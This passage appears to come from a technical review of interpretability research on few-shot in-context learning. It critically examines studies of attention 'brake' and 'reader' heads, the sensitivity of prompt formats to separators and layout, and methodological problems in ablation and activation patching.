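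Gao and Gao's brake heads, attention heads that push the model's output away from the most recent label, may correct a bias toward recent labels. Qwen3-4B has 24 of them, in layers 22 to 34. When they were removed, the model preferred whichever label came last. When they were left in place, the model had no consistent preference for late labels with 12 demonstrations in the prompt, but with six, the heads produced a bias against the latest label.

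The same change between 6 and 12 demonstrations appeared in SmolLM3, where three heads account for most of the effect of order. Gao and Gao did not run this comparison in Llama 3.2. They found a set of brakes there, but identified them only by their effect on the average margin.

A correction that works on average can still fail on individual prompts. Reordering 12 demonstrations left the mean margin unchanged but shifted it by more than 1 nat on half of the prompts. The mean margin on Gao and Gao's 12-demonstration prompts with invented words was 0.68 nats, so a shift of that size can easily reverse an answer.

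The unchanged mean is weak evidence that the model is insensitive to order. If the original orders were already random, as the printed examples suggest, reshuffling them replaces one random order with another, so the expected mean would be the same even for a model that always repeated the last label. Plotting the margin against the position of the last matching demonstration, with and without the brakes, gives better evidence.

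The brakes also do more than correct for recency. Removing them raised the average margin of the right label by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for removing 24 random heads. A bias towards the last label helps when that label is right and hurts when it is wrong, so its effects roughly cancel across balanced prompts, and most of the 1.39 nats must come from something else. Gao and Gao describe the brakes as opposing whatever label the model is copying, which would weaken correct answers as well as recent ones.

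A sharper experiment would separate the effect of the label sequence from the effect of how the sentences are arranged. The experimenter could swap sentences that share a label, which keeps the label sequence fixed, then change the label sequence, and do both with and without the brakes. If the brakes mainly correct for recent labels, removing them should greatly increase the effect of the label sequence and hardly change the effect of swapping sentences. The experiment would also show how much of the one-nat movement does not depend on which label came last.

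Gao and Gao tried to find out where the brakes come from by training the model further. They expected recency to reduce accuracy on prompts with many demonstrations, so that training on such prompts would strengthen the brakes. They trained two adapters (small sets of added weights) for 400 steps each, one on prompts with many demonstrations and the other on prompts with few.

The prediction failed, because removing the brakes after training raised the margin by about as much as it had before, 1.32 nats in the many-demonstration model and 1.44 in the other. The readers changed instead, and removing them now lowered the margin about three times as much as before training in both models. The brakes may need longer training to change, or recency may not have reduced accuracy enough in those prompts to matter. A change in the average margin also doesn't show whether training made the models more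 or less likely to repeat the last label.

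## Why the format of the prompt changes the answer

The format of a few-shot prompt is everything that can change while the demonstrations, their labels and the query stay the same. It includes the characters between the parts, the spacing, the capitals, field names such as "Review:" and any wording around the examples. Here is the start of the film prompt in another format, followed by its query:

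```
REVIEW: The acting was wonderful || SENTIMENT: positive
REVIEW: I left before the end || SENTIMENT: negative
REVIEW: I would happily watch it again || SENTIMENT:
```

Min and colleagues found that demonstrations help partly because they pair each input with a label. Both versions of the film prompt pair inputs with labels, but a model may answer them differently.

Melanie Sclar and colleagues measured this effect in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (2025), Su, Zhang and colleagues cite a difference of up to 76 points from that work, on tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't measure the effect of a typical format change. Su and colleagues themselves tested a much smaller change.

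### One character between the demonstrations

They varied only the character that separates one demonstration from the next. They tried 30 of them, including the newline, the comma and the hash sign, on three sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA. These are the highest and lowest accuracies over the 30 characters, in per cent, for four instruction-tuned models:

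| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 52.0 / 33.7 | 47.7 / 41.9 | 51.4 / 22.3 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 60.2 / 30.8 | 69.7 / 59.2 | 81.4 / 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 65.0 / 40.1 | 48.8 / 47.0 | 82.6 / 77.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 80.2 / 64.2 | 69.8 / 67.2 | 74.9 / 35.0 |

The effect depends heavily on the questions. Qwen's accuracy varies by 25 points on MMLU and by less than 2 on ARC-Challenge. A single character can also account for most of the variation in accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma scores between 79.0 and 81.4 per cent with 29 of the characters, but only 65.0 per cent with the question mark.

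Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are just as brittle. The 70-billion-parameter Llama has a wider range than the 8-billion-parameter version on CommonsenseQA, but a slightly narrower one on MMLU and less than half the range on ARC-Challenge. They also claim that the choice of character can put any model in the lead. For the three smaller models, their full MMLU results support this only if the models can get different characters. When all three use the same character, Qwen leads for 25 of the characters, Gemma for five and Llama for none.

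In the same results, two of the 30 separators, the newline and the exclamation mark, do well in all three model families, and Su and colleagues recommend them. For the other 28, how well a separator works in one of the three smaller models does little to predict how well it works in another. The MMLU scores of these models have pairwise correlations of 0.35 to 0.50 over all 30 characters, but only 0.09 to 0.17 without the newline and the exclamation mark. With a hash sign, for example, Gemma gets its fourth-highest score and Qwen its second-lowest.

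Multiple-choice questions test knowledge that the model mostly has already. Su and colleagues also used Banking77, a set of bank customers' messages sorted by purpose, and replaced its labels with names such as "class_00", so that a model had to learn from the prompt which label went with which messages. The smaller Llama's accuracy ranged from 20 to 80 per cent depending on whether a space or a newline separated the demonstrations, and the separator still mattered when the number of demonstrations rose from two to ten. Format can therefore affect how well a model learns a task as well as how well it recalls known answers.

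One possible reason is that the model can't tell where a demonstration ends. Adding a line that names the separator raised Qwen's average MMLU accuracy from 49.7 to 63.9 per cent, which supports this explanation, but the two Llama models gained only about 3 points. On CommonsenseQA the Llama models gained 26 and 28 points, but there the new line also told the model that multiple-choice questions would follow, which the original prompt apparently did not. The smaller Llama also became more sensitive on CommonsenseQA despite its higher average, with its range widening from 29 to 46 points.

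A result in the appendix suggests that the sensitivity is avoidable. Su and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama further on an ordinary set of instructions and replies, and its MMLU accuracy then stayed between 57.0 and 58.1 per cent for all 30 characters. Training with randomly varied separators did not improve on this. They count the experiment as a failed remedy, but accuracy already varied by only about one point, so there was little to improve. They give no scores for the model before the instruction training, so it is unclear whether that training made it stable.

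Su and colleagues looked for a mechanism in a dictionary task, where the prompt lists keys with their values and the model must give the value for one key. The smaller Llama model's accuracy ranged from 0 to 95 per cent depending on the separator. They measured what they call attention scores, and the right key's score relative to the other keys was 25 per cent higher with newlines than with spaces. They conclude that a good separator directs the model's attention to the right part of the prompt.

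The analysis uses feature ablation, which removes part of the input and records how the output changes. This measures how much the answer depends on a key, not how much any head attends to it. A model that answers correctly has to depend on the right key, so we would expect a higher score whatever the separator does inside the model. The analysis doesn't identify any heads, and it compares only two separators in one model.

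### A different answer or a different string

A prompt's format can change the words a model uses without changing which answer is most probable. Suppose that after the film prompt a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.30, "Positive" 0.35 and "negative" 0.32. A scorer that compares only the two lower-case words picks "negative", although the words that mean positive have a total probability of 0.65. A new format that makes the capital letter less likely would appear to correct the answer.

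*Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity* (2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. This objection applies most strongly to Su and colleagues' result for GPT-4o, whose accuracy on MMLU ranged from 33.0 per cent with a question mark to 78.6 per cent with an "at" sign. They couldn't get the log-probabilities they needed through OpenAI's interface, so they let the model write a reply and used a text filter to extract the answer letter. The standard filter misread the replies, so they wrote another, but they don't report how often the new one failed. Some of the 46-point range may come from correct answers in a form the filter didn't expect.

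For the open models they compared the log-probabilities of the possible answers, so there was no reply to misread. Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, also took the most probable of the valid answer letters. They compared four formats: a block layout with a line for each option, a compact version of it, running prose, and a layout with capitals, double bars and semicolons. Their results on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, give these differences between the best and worst format, in percentage points:

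| Model | No demonstrations | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 34.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 28.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Mistral, 7B | 17.6 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 15.2 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

A model can't lose points here by writing something other than a letter, so that kind of scoring error can't explain the differences. But comparing letters can give the wrong result if a model was about to begin with "The correct answer is", because the letter it ranks highest at that point may not be the one it would have gone on to write. Demonstrations that end in a bare letter make this less likely, which may partly explain why the gaps shrink so much with only two demonstrations.

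To measure how much of the effect comes from scoring, an experimenter could let each model finish its reply in every format, then have a person, or a second model whose judgments have been checked against people's, decide which option each reply gives. Any remaining difference between formats would be a change in the model's answer.

Coskun and colleagues' formats also carry over between models better than Su and colleagues' separators did. Without demonstrations, the compact block layout is best or tied for best in all five models, and either the prose or the double-bar layout is worst. Poor transfer therefore seems to hold more for small, arbitrary differences than for large differences in layout.

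### What a mechanism would have to do

The effect of a format $f$ can be split into two terms, as the effect of demonstration order was earlier. The term $b_f$ is a push towards one label that is the same for every query, and $c_f(q)$ is an effect specific to each query $q$. A mechanistic explanation has to show how a semicolon can change either term, and making both labels more likely by the same factor would change neither.

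Format could plausibly change the answer in several ways. Capitals and spaces can change the tokens themselves, so "positive" and "POSITIVE" begin as different vectors. A separator may help attention heads find where a sentence begins, and without it a label might pick up content from the wrong review. Separator tokens also take some of the attention that would otherwise go to the rest of the prompt. On the Bayesian view, the format is evidence about what kind of text this is, and a model's training text may contain far more reviews separated by newlines than by question marks. Which formats work would then depend on each model's training text, so we would expect them to transfer poorly between models. Three studies from 2026 examine how formats affect a model's output or internal states, and a fourth uses a theorem to address the problem.

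### How far a rewording moves the hidden state

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the log-probability $\log p$ of the correct answer as a function of the residual stream in a given layer. If two versions of a prompt lead to the states $h_0$ and $h_1$, and $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

$$\lvert \Delta \log p \rvert \approx \lvert \nabla \log p(h_0) \cdot \Delta h \rvert \le \lVert \nabla \log p(h_0) \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert .$$

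If the right side of the bound were close to zero, the two versions of the prompt would have to get nearly the same log-probability. Liu and Chu measured the right side in 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates for each question and no demonstrations. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the distance between the states grew from almost nothing in the first layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but too slowly to stop the bound from rising. They conclude that language models separate prompts with the same meaning, whereas an image classifier would draw similar inputs together.

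The difference can be small even when its upper bound is high. For example, a gradient of length 0.05 and a distance of 70 give a bound of 3.5 nats, but the predicted difference is zero if the two vectors are at right angles and 0.35 nats if the cosine between them is 0.1. The approximation also holds only for small distances, whereas the main finding is that the distances become large. Within each model family, a higher average bound correlated with more changed answers, but each family included only two or three models.

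Tests of individual changes support the idea that tokens matter more than meaning. On a set of open-ended instructions, typing errors changed the model's internal state most, followed by surface changes such as extra spaces and switched capitals, and then synonyms. A human reader would probably have ranked synonyms first, since only they change the words.

Liu and Chu also intervened while the model processed one version of a question, overwriting its hidden state in one layer with the state from another version. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, the average difference in log-probability between versions fell from 2.49 nats to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 at the halfway point and to 0.73 at three quarters. The same pattern appeared in all 11 models.

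This is causal evidence, though some reduction in the difference was almost certain. Replacing the states at every position would have made the rest of the two runs identical and the difference zero. Presumably only the state at the last position was replaced, and the remaining difference comes from what later layers still read from the original tokens. If so, roughly a third of the effect of wording had reached the last position a quarter of the way through the layers, and about 70 per cent had reached it three quarters of the way through. This helps locate the depth at which the effect arrives, but it doesn't identify the attention heads involved or separate the format from everything else in the state.

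Their outcome measure also mixes the two kinds of change that researchers in the scoring debate try to separate. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" and others end with the last option. Without "Answer:", every letter is less likely to be the next token, so the log-probability of the correct one falls even if the letters' relative probabilities stay the same. This problem may also affect their finding that, in all but the two smallest GPT-2 models, the template explains more of the variation in the answer's logit than the question does. The difference in log-probability between the correct letter and the most likely wrong one would have been a better measure.

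### Combinations of words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, ask which words in a question the model uses together. They mask words in every possible combination and record the log-odds $v$ of the correct answer each time. The interaction of a set of words $S$ is what the set adds beyond all its smaller parts:

$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |S'|}\, v(S').$$

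Suppose $v$ is 0 with everything masked, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" visible and 1.5 with both visible. The interaction of "green" and "hand" is then 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.2, which reflects the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner. Qin and colleagues computed such interactions under five templates that differ only in details such as capitals and separators, and compared them across the templates.

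In 50 open models, many interactions changed considerably between templates. When the answer changed, about half of the strong interactions reversed their sign. Most strong interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Accuracy can therefore hide a good deal of change, as it did with random labels. On a measure of relative change, where 0 means identical interactions and 2 is the maximum, models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Small absolute changes can produce high scores when the values themselves are small. For example, an interaction that goes from 0.12 to 0.04 scores 1.

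Within each model family, larger models were more stable, and instruction-tuned models were almost always more stable than their base versions. Adding demonstrations also increased stability, mostly with the first one. In each case, the gain came mainly from interactions among few words, which were already the most stable kind.

These results describe the function that the model computes. The interactions have one free number for each masked input, so they reproduce the model's output on every such input by construction, and the good fit is no evidence that the network works through such combinations of words. Qin and colleagues mask words but never intervene on a head or a layer. They explain that demonstrations help because small combinations of words become more stable, but this is a correlation that itself needs a mechanism. Like Liu and Chu, they score the correct answer against all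 other tokens, so the score also reflects changes in how likely the model is to output any answer letter.

### The shape of the hidden states

Coskun and colleagues measured the isotropy of many questions' hidden states in each layer. Isotropy is high if the states vary about equally in all directions, and low if most of the variation lies along a few. In all five models, it rose through the early layers, then dropped sharply between two neighbouring layers in the middle of the network or later. After the drop, the hidden states of questions with the same correct letter formed clusters, and the answer became readable from the state.

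The drop came at the same layer in all four formats, so format did not change where the model settled on a letter, but the size of the drop varied. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama on OpenBookQA without demonstrations, the larger a format's drop, the higher its accuracy. Across all formats, datasets and numbers of demonstrations, steeper drops correlated with higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.84), though much of that could come from some datasets being easier than others. A bad format may prevent clusters from forming, or the clusters may be weak because the model already has less evidence for the right letter.

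They tested the drop's causal role by removing the ten directions of greatest variation just after it. Accuracy fell from 79 to 41 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B, but only from 86 to 82 per cent in Qwen3-8B, where the clusters reappeared about five layers later. Removing the same number of directions in the preceding layers reduced accuracy only slightly. The test shows that those directions matter for the answer, but it doesn't show why formats differ, because they ran it only in the block format.

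Coskun and colleagues also cite a more specific clue from Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), who traced the choice of an option to a few attention heads in middle layers. When unusual symbols replaced the option letters, the answer emerged only in later layers, so this kind of format change evidently alters where in the model the answer is computed.

### When more demonstrations help

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) prove in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* that the effect of a prompt template (an instruction such as "add the two numbers") on the output generally has an upper limit that shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. They assume that the data come from one of a finite set of tasks.

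Simple Bayesian arithmetic shows why the effect of a misleading instruction could fade as demonstrations are added, though it is not their proof. Suppose the instruction favours the wrong task by 20 to 1 and each demonstration favours the right one by 3 to 1. With equal priors, the odds for the right task after $n$ demonstrations are $3^n / 20$, because the instruction counts only once while each demonstration multiplies the odds by 3. The odds are 0.15 after one demonstration, 1.35 after three and about 36 after six.

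A separator differs because it recurs with every demonstration. Suppose it makes each demonstration harder to read, so that each favours the right task by only 1.2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Six demonstrations then give odds of about 3 to 1 instead of 729 to 1. Tong and colleagues note an exception to their rule: the effect need not fade when prompts carry different incorrect instructions for different demonstrations. Extending the result to punctuation would require a further argument.

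Results differ on whether adding demonstrations makes a model less sensitive to format. In Coskun and colleagues' experiments, the gaps between formats shrank sharply with two demonstrations, and Qin and colleagues found that the first demonstration brought the largest gain in stability. In Su and colleagues' Banking77 test, however, the separator still mattered with ten demonstrations. That separator goes between demonstrations, so it has no role in a prompt without them, whereas the layout of a question is present from the start. A first demonstration can help the model process an odd layout, but each further one adds another place where an odd separator can cause errors.

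The gap between formats does not always shrink smoothly as demonstrations are added. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best and worst formats for Qwen3-8B differed by 0.7 points with no demonstrations, 19.5 with two and 1.3 with four. The block format's score fell sharply with two demonstrations, and it was also the worst format at that number for three of the other four models. A bound that decays with the number of demonstrations allows for such a jump but does not explain it.

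### Patching one format into another

Activation patching between two formats of the same few-shot prompt would directly test the possible routes by which format changes the answer. Gao and Gao's circuit provides specific places to patch. They used a single template, so the experiment would also test whether the circuit works in other formats.

The experimenter should start with the smallest change, such as replacing each newline between the demonstrations in the film prompt with a semicolon. If each separator is one token that does not merge with its neighbours, every word keeps its position, so position encoding can't cause the difference. From many sets of demonstrations, the experimenter selects those where the separator changes the margin a lot, then confirms the effect on new queries for the same sets.

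Two measurements should come before any patching. Testing queries from both classes would separate a general push towards one label, $b_f$, from effects on particular queries. Running each format with ordinary labels and then with flipped labels would show whether the separator changes the part of the margin due to the demonstrations, $R$, or the part due to meaning, $P$.

The experimenter then patches values from the newline run into the semicolon run, one group at a time, and measures how much of the newline margin returns. Each group tests a different explanation:

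| Values copied from the newline run | What a restored margin would suggest |
|---|---|
| States at the label tokens, after the layers that write in the class | The separator disturbs the link between a sentence and its label |
| States at the separator tokens | The separators hold information that later positions use |
| Outputs of the heads that bring the query's class to the last arrow | The separator changes how the model reads the query |
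| Attention weights of the reader heads | The separators draw attention away from the matching labels, or matching itself fails |
| Outputs of late MLPs at the last arrow | The separator changes the pull of the label words' ordinary meaning |

Several groups may restore the margin, because a fault at the label tokens will also appear in everything that reads from them. The earliest group that restores it is the best candidate for the source. To check this, the experimenter can copy that group's values from the semicolon run into the newline run, which should lower the margin correspondingly. Patching random heads from the same layers gives a baseline, as does patching from a third format with the same margin as the semicolon format.

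If no single group restores much of the margin but all of them together do, the format acts through many small changes, and a short list of responsible heads would not explain its effect. If the label-token patch works for semicolons but not for capitals or field names, different kinds of format change work through different mechanisms.

The same experiment could explain why formats transfer poorly between models. Gemma and Qwen respond in opposite ways to the hash sign, so an experimenter could compare it with the newline in both. The hash sign might disturb the same stage in each model, but more strongly in Qwen. Or it might break the link between sentences and labels in Qwen but only shift a preference for one label in Gemma. In that case, there would be little reason to expect a format that suits one model to suit the other.

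## Why the proposed mechanisms have not settled the matter

Patching one format into another is informative only if researchers know which components to patch, and they don't yet agree on that. Some of the disagreement is about how models work, but much of it comes from differences in measurement.

### Different heads for the same job

Yang and colleagues say that learning heads, which favour the correct label over its rivals, attend mostly to the query. Gao and Gao's reader heads also favour the correct label, but they attend to matching labels in the demonstrations. In the film prompt, the learning heads would attend mostly to "I would happily watch it again", and the reader heads to the labels after the two earlier positive reviews.

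Yang and colleagues score a head by what it writes directly towards the label words, while Gao and Gao also count effects that pass through later layers. Only about a third of what Gao and Gao's reader heads write goes straight to the logits. Another quarter to a third goes through late attention heads, and about 40 per cent through late MLPs. A score based on direct writing therefore misses most of what a reader head does.

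The heads on the two lists may also carry out neighbouring steps. Gao and Gao's circuit includes heads that attend to the query sentence and bring its class to the last arrow, and these could be among Yang and colleagues' learning heads. Some reader heads could then be recognition heads, which attend to labels. The two groups can't match exactly, since removing recognition heads did little harm when the labels were "0" and "1", while removing reader heads does harm with arbitrary labels. But Yang and colleagues chose their recognition heads on prompts with ordinary label words. The 110 heads that Gao and Gao added for word labels attend in the same way with symbols, but barely affect the answer there. If the recognition heads were of this kind, that would explain why removing them did little harm with "0" and "1". Both studies included the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2, so researchers could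 check this by scoring its heads with both studies' methods on the same prompts.

Even within one model, the scoring rule can determine which heads count as "learning heads". Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, ranking heads by how much they raise the correct label's logit. Removing the "learning heads" it selected did not reduce the model to guessing among the labels, and these heads overlapped heavily with the recognition heads. They concluded that the simpler rule had failed to find the real learning heads. That is plausible, but it means they judged the rule partly by whether it produced two separable groups, so the separation is not an independent finding.

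The term "induction head" has a similar problem. Olsson and colleagues defined these heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens. Yang and colleagues instead added up a head's attention from the last position to all the labels in a few-shot prompt. A head that attends to labels for any reason scores highly on that measure, so it's not surprising that removing the highest-scoring heads stopped the model from answering with a label. When Gao and Gao removed sixteen heads with high scores on a generic induction measure from Llama 3.2, the margin rose by about one nat.

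### Separating the type of task from the pairs

*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) divides few-shot learning differently, into task schema and binding. The task schema is the type of task, such as giving a sport for each name, and binding is the particular pairs, such as Tim with basketball. Kim tested nine models with 370 million to 13 billion parameters, including Mamba, which has no attention heads.

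To move the schema, Kim copied the output of a late MLP at the last position from a prompt that paired names with foods into one that paired them with sports. Food words became more likely in every trial. To move a binding, Kim copied the whole residual stream at the last position from a prompt where Tim goes with basketball into one where he goes with tennis. The model then answered "basketball" 62 per cent of the time.

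Kim calls this a double dissociation, which normally means that one intervention changes A but not B, and another changes B but not A. These experiments don't have that form, because the residual stream includes the outputs of earlier MLPs, so the binding patch can change the schema too. The success rates aren't comparable either. The schema patch counted as a success if food words in general became more likely, while the binding patch had to make one exact word the top answer. Kim also took the residual stream near the end of a 24-layer model, where it may already contain the answer "basketball" and no longer depend on the link with Tim.

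Kim's explanation of the failures is also poorly supported. Kim attributes most of them to a bias towards recent demonstrations, because 8 of 11 failures repeated another demonstration's answer. But that count includes answers from anywhere in the prompt, not just recent ones. Kim also argues that strong prior knowledge makes binding harder, but one passage reports 83.3 per cent success for answers with strong prior knowledge and 41.7 per cent for those with little, while another reverses the figures.

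The evidence for a transferable schema is better. When Llama-2-7B was asked for an animal's sound without demonstrations, adding the schema vector raised the probability of the right answer from 0.3 to 68.5 per cent. A vector from a different task raised it only to 0.5 per cent, and a random vector to 2.4 per cent. This resembles the results with function vectors and doesn't require binding to be a separate mechanism. It is also consistent with Yang and colleagues' decision to look for recognition in attention heads, since a late MLP can only use what attention heads have brought to it.

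### What to put in place of a removed head

Gao and Gao tested whether the heads they named are enough by keeping those heads and replacing the output of every other head at the last arrow. The result depended heavily on what they replaced it with.

The first test kept 67 named heads and replaced the outputs of the others with averages over natural text. The named heads preserved none of the margin. With rare words as labels, the result was −0.79 nats for the named heads, −0.83 for a random set of the same size and −0.82 when no heads were kept. When the replacements came from matched prompts and twelve heads were added, the circuit preserved about 60 per cent of the margin.

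A head's average output over natural text combines every kind of position, from the middle of a sentence to the end of a paragraph. At the last arrow of a few-shot prompt, many heads presumably respond to features that all such prompts share, such as the fact that a label comes next. Replacing a head's output with its natural-text average removes this shared information along with the information about the answer. The natural-text averages were 2.5 times as far from the heads' real outputs as averages over the test prompts were. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads, so the test made over a thousand such replacements at once. This produced a residual stream unlike anything the late layers normally receive, and even the right heads can't have much effect if the layers that read their outputs no longer work properly.

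Averages over matched prompts keep what the prompts share and mainly remove what differs, such as which label is correct. This better tests which heads carry the answer, but the other heads still supply the context. The model also runs normally at all positions before the last arrow. The test therefore measures how well the named heads read an answer from label tokens that the whole model has already processed.

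The table gives the margins, in nats, implied by Gao and Gao's figures. "Resampled" means each replacement is the head's output on another matched prompt.

| Heads kept at the last arrow | Replacement for the others | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 79 named heads | Matched average | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 79 named heads | Resampled | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random set of about the same size | Resampled | 0.16 | −0.10 |
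| No heads | Resampled | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| 189 named heads | Resampled | 2.40 | 1.44 |

"About 60 per cent" thus covers a range from 49 to 77 per cent. The last row is harder to interpret. Gao and Gao regard the 189 heads as a complete circuit within the layers where it operates, because these heads perform at least as well as the intact model. But a faithful circuit should match the intact model, and with rare words the 189 heads differ from it by 1.26 nats, compared with 0.47 for the 79 heads. The larger set evidently leaves out many heads that suppress the answer.

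Matched prompts can also introduce errors that are harder to notice. Gao and Gao's list of prompts repeated the same sentences with several pairs of labels, one after another, and they at first took the replacements from the next prompt in the list. This was often the same prompt with other labels, so the supposedly neutral replacements contained information about the right answer. On symbol labels, the 79 heads seemed to outperform the intact model by 0.49 nats, but they fell short of it by 0.28 nats with a properly matched prompt. In the word-label set, the next prompt could have the labels flipped, which supplied evidence for the wrong answer. Correcting the mistake reversed one of their results for SmolLM3.

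### Why no single head matters much

Removing any one attention head from Qwen3-4B worsens its predictions by at most 0.14 nats. Removing the most important reader head worsens them by 0.09 nats, while removing twenty reader heads together worsens them by 0.74 nats.

Gao and Gao explain the large number of heads by a limit on how much each can write. The direct contribution of head $i$ to the margin is at most

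$$\frac{m_i\, \lVert W_{OV}^{(i)}\, \Delta v \rVert\, \lVert w \rVert}{\rho}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the head's attention to the labels, and $\Delta v$ is the difference between the head's inputs from the two labels. The matrix $W_{OV}^{(i)}$ turns this difference into the head's output, $w$ is the direction that separates the labels in the logits, and $\rho$ is the scale of the final residual stream. The largest measured contribution from one head is 0.2 nats, the figure used earlier to calculate the minimum of seven heads. Changing the query's class can change one head's contribution from +0.2 to −0.2 nats, so a total change of 1.3 nats requires at least four heads. In practice, 14 heads account for half of that change and 46 for 80 per cent.

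This arithmetic explains less than Gao and Gao suggest. The 0.2 was measured in a trained model, so it doesn't explain why training kept each head so weak. The bound also covers only direct writing, but about two thirds of the readers' effect passes through later layers, where a single reader could in principle have a larger influence. It doesn't rule out one crucial head earlier in the chain either.

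Amplifying a few readers did not replace the rest, which suggests that weak output is not the only reason the model uses many. Doubling the output of three readers in the intact model raised the margin by 0.40 nats with rare words and 0.25 with symbols. But without the other seventeen, amplifying these three fell well short of making up the loss. The shortfall was greatest with symbols, where quadrupling their output recovered only 0.06 of the 0.50 nats lost.

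Gao and Gao attribute the result to missing information, but amplification could also have disrupted the later layers, because it enlarges everything a head writes, including parts unrelated to the label. An eightfold increase lowered the margin even with all the other readers in place. Repeating the test with many different trios would help tell the two explanations apart. If readers carry different information, trios that attend to different demonstrations should recover more than trios that attend to the same ones.

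Removing heads one at a time can miss a function that many heads share. In Llama 3.2, Gao and Gao removed 288 heads individually, and none changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, but removing the 24 strongest brake heads together raised it by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for a random set. The sum of individual effects also doesn't always match the joint effect. For the unnamed heads in two layers of Qwen3-4B, the individual effects summed to −0.01 nats with rare words, but removing the heads together caused a loss of 0.36.

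### What holds in three models

Gao and Gao repeated many of their experiments in two other models. They count a link as replicated if the effect has the same sign, its confidence interval excludes zero and the matched control does little. The main results are as follows:

| Link | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label tokens hold the label's identity and the sentence's class | Yes | Yes | Yes |
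| Share of a class change carried by twenty readers (rare words / symbols) | 60% / 57% | 105% / 117% | 45% / 54% |
| Late attention heads pass on the readers' output | Yes | Yes | No |
| The repeat signal acts partly through the readers' queries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removing the repeat-detecting heads affects the answer as predicted | Yes | No | No |
| Two heads carry much of the query's class | Yes | No, more heads share it | No, more heads share it |
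| Removing brake heads raises the margin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The attention formula works for longer prompts | No | Not tested | No |

Some of this agreement follows from the architecture. If two prompts differ only at their label tokens, copying those tokens' keys and values at every layer must reproduce the whole difference. Gao and Gao prove that this would happen even in an untrained transformer, so only patches limited to some layers or to the values alone are informative. The softmax also forces unmatched attention to land somewhere. Replicating a link in another model adds little support if the architecture guarantees that link.

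The parts that depend on training vary more between models. When no label repeats, Llama still answers with a label in 67 per cent of prompts, compared with 10 per cent for Qwen. In SmolLM3, removing the repeat detectors moved the signal in the expected direction but raised the margin by 0.90 nats. Changing the class of one demonstration's sentence moved the margin by 2.87 nats in Qwen and 0.23 in Llama, though Gao and Gao ran different numbers of prompts on the two models.

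The same two researchers produced all three sets of results using the same prompt layout, so a mistake in their method can affect the results for every model, as the mismatched replacements did. A replication by another team with its own prompts would be more convincing than testing a fourth model in the same way.

### Carrying a computation into another prompt

An attention head may be necessary for a task and contain readable information about it without storing the computation in a form that works in another prompt. Quirke tested this by moving heads' outputs between prompts that asked for different computations. The tests covered arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations had the full set of controls.

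Time arithmetic in a Qwen model shows the problem. Removing five selected attention heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.88 nats, but by at most 0.49 nats on other kinds of task. Restoring the leading head's normal output while the model read the question reversed 82 per cent of that drop. By the usual standards, this head looks like part of a mechanism for time arithmetic.

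Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21 nats. An output from another subtraction prompt raised it more, by 1.34 nats, so the head apparently carried something about the general context of the prompt rather than a specific instruction to add.

None of the tested heads cleanly transferred a computation, but other components still might, and none of the tasks was few-shot labelling. Quirke's method did detect function vectors when they were inserted into prompts that left the task unclear, but overriding a prompt that already specifies a task is harder. In small networks trained to add and subtract, he found a state that could override the specified task in only one of three training runs.

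Yang and colleagues' success in adding recognition heads' outputs to prompts without demonstrations is therefore the easier kind of evidence. Kim's binding experiment does override an existing answer, but it needs a control in which "basketball" is the right answer for an unrelated reason. If patching from that prompt worked equally well, the patch would be moving the answer word itself rather than its link with Tim.

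Gao and Gao come closer to meeting this standard. They patched activations between prompts that differed in one place, and patches from a sentence of the same class moved the margin by at most 0.06 nats. But they used the same task and layout for both prompts in each pair, so they have not shown that a reader's output would work in a prompt about something else.

### Small open models and large closed ones

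The best-known few-shot results came from GPT-3 and PaLM. OpenAI and Google have not released the weights of these models, so outside researchers can't remove an attention head from either one or patch its residual stream. Yang and colleagues studied open models with up to 34 billion weights, but Gao and Gao's more detailed circuit work went no higher than 8 billion.

The prompts also differ. Wei and colleagues' flipped-label prompts had 32 demonstrations, while Gao and Gao mostly used 12 or fewer, and Gao and Gao's attention formula fails at 18. Min and colleagues' random-label tests included multiple-choice questions, where the possible answers change with every question. A circuit that matches a sentence to one of two recurring labels would need additions to explain the results on those questions.

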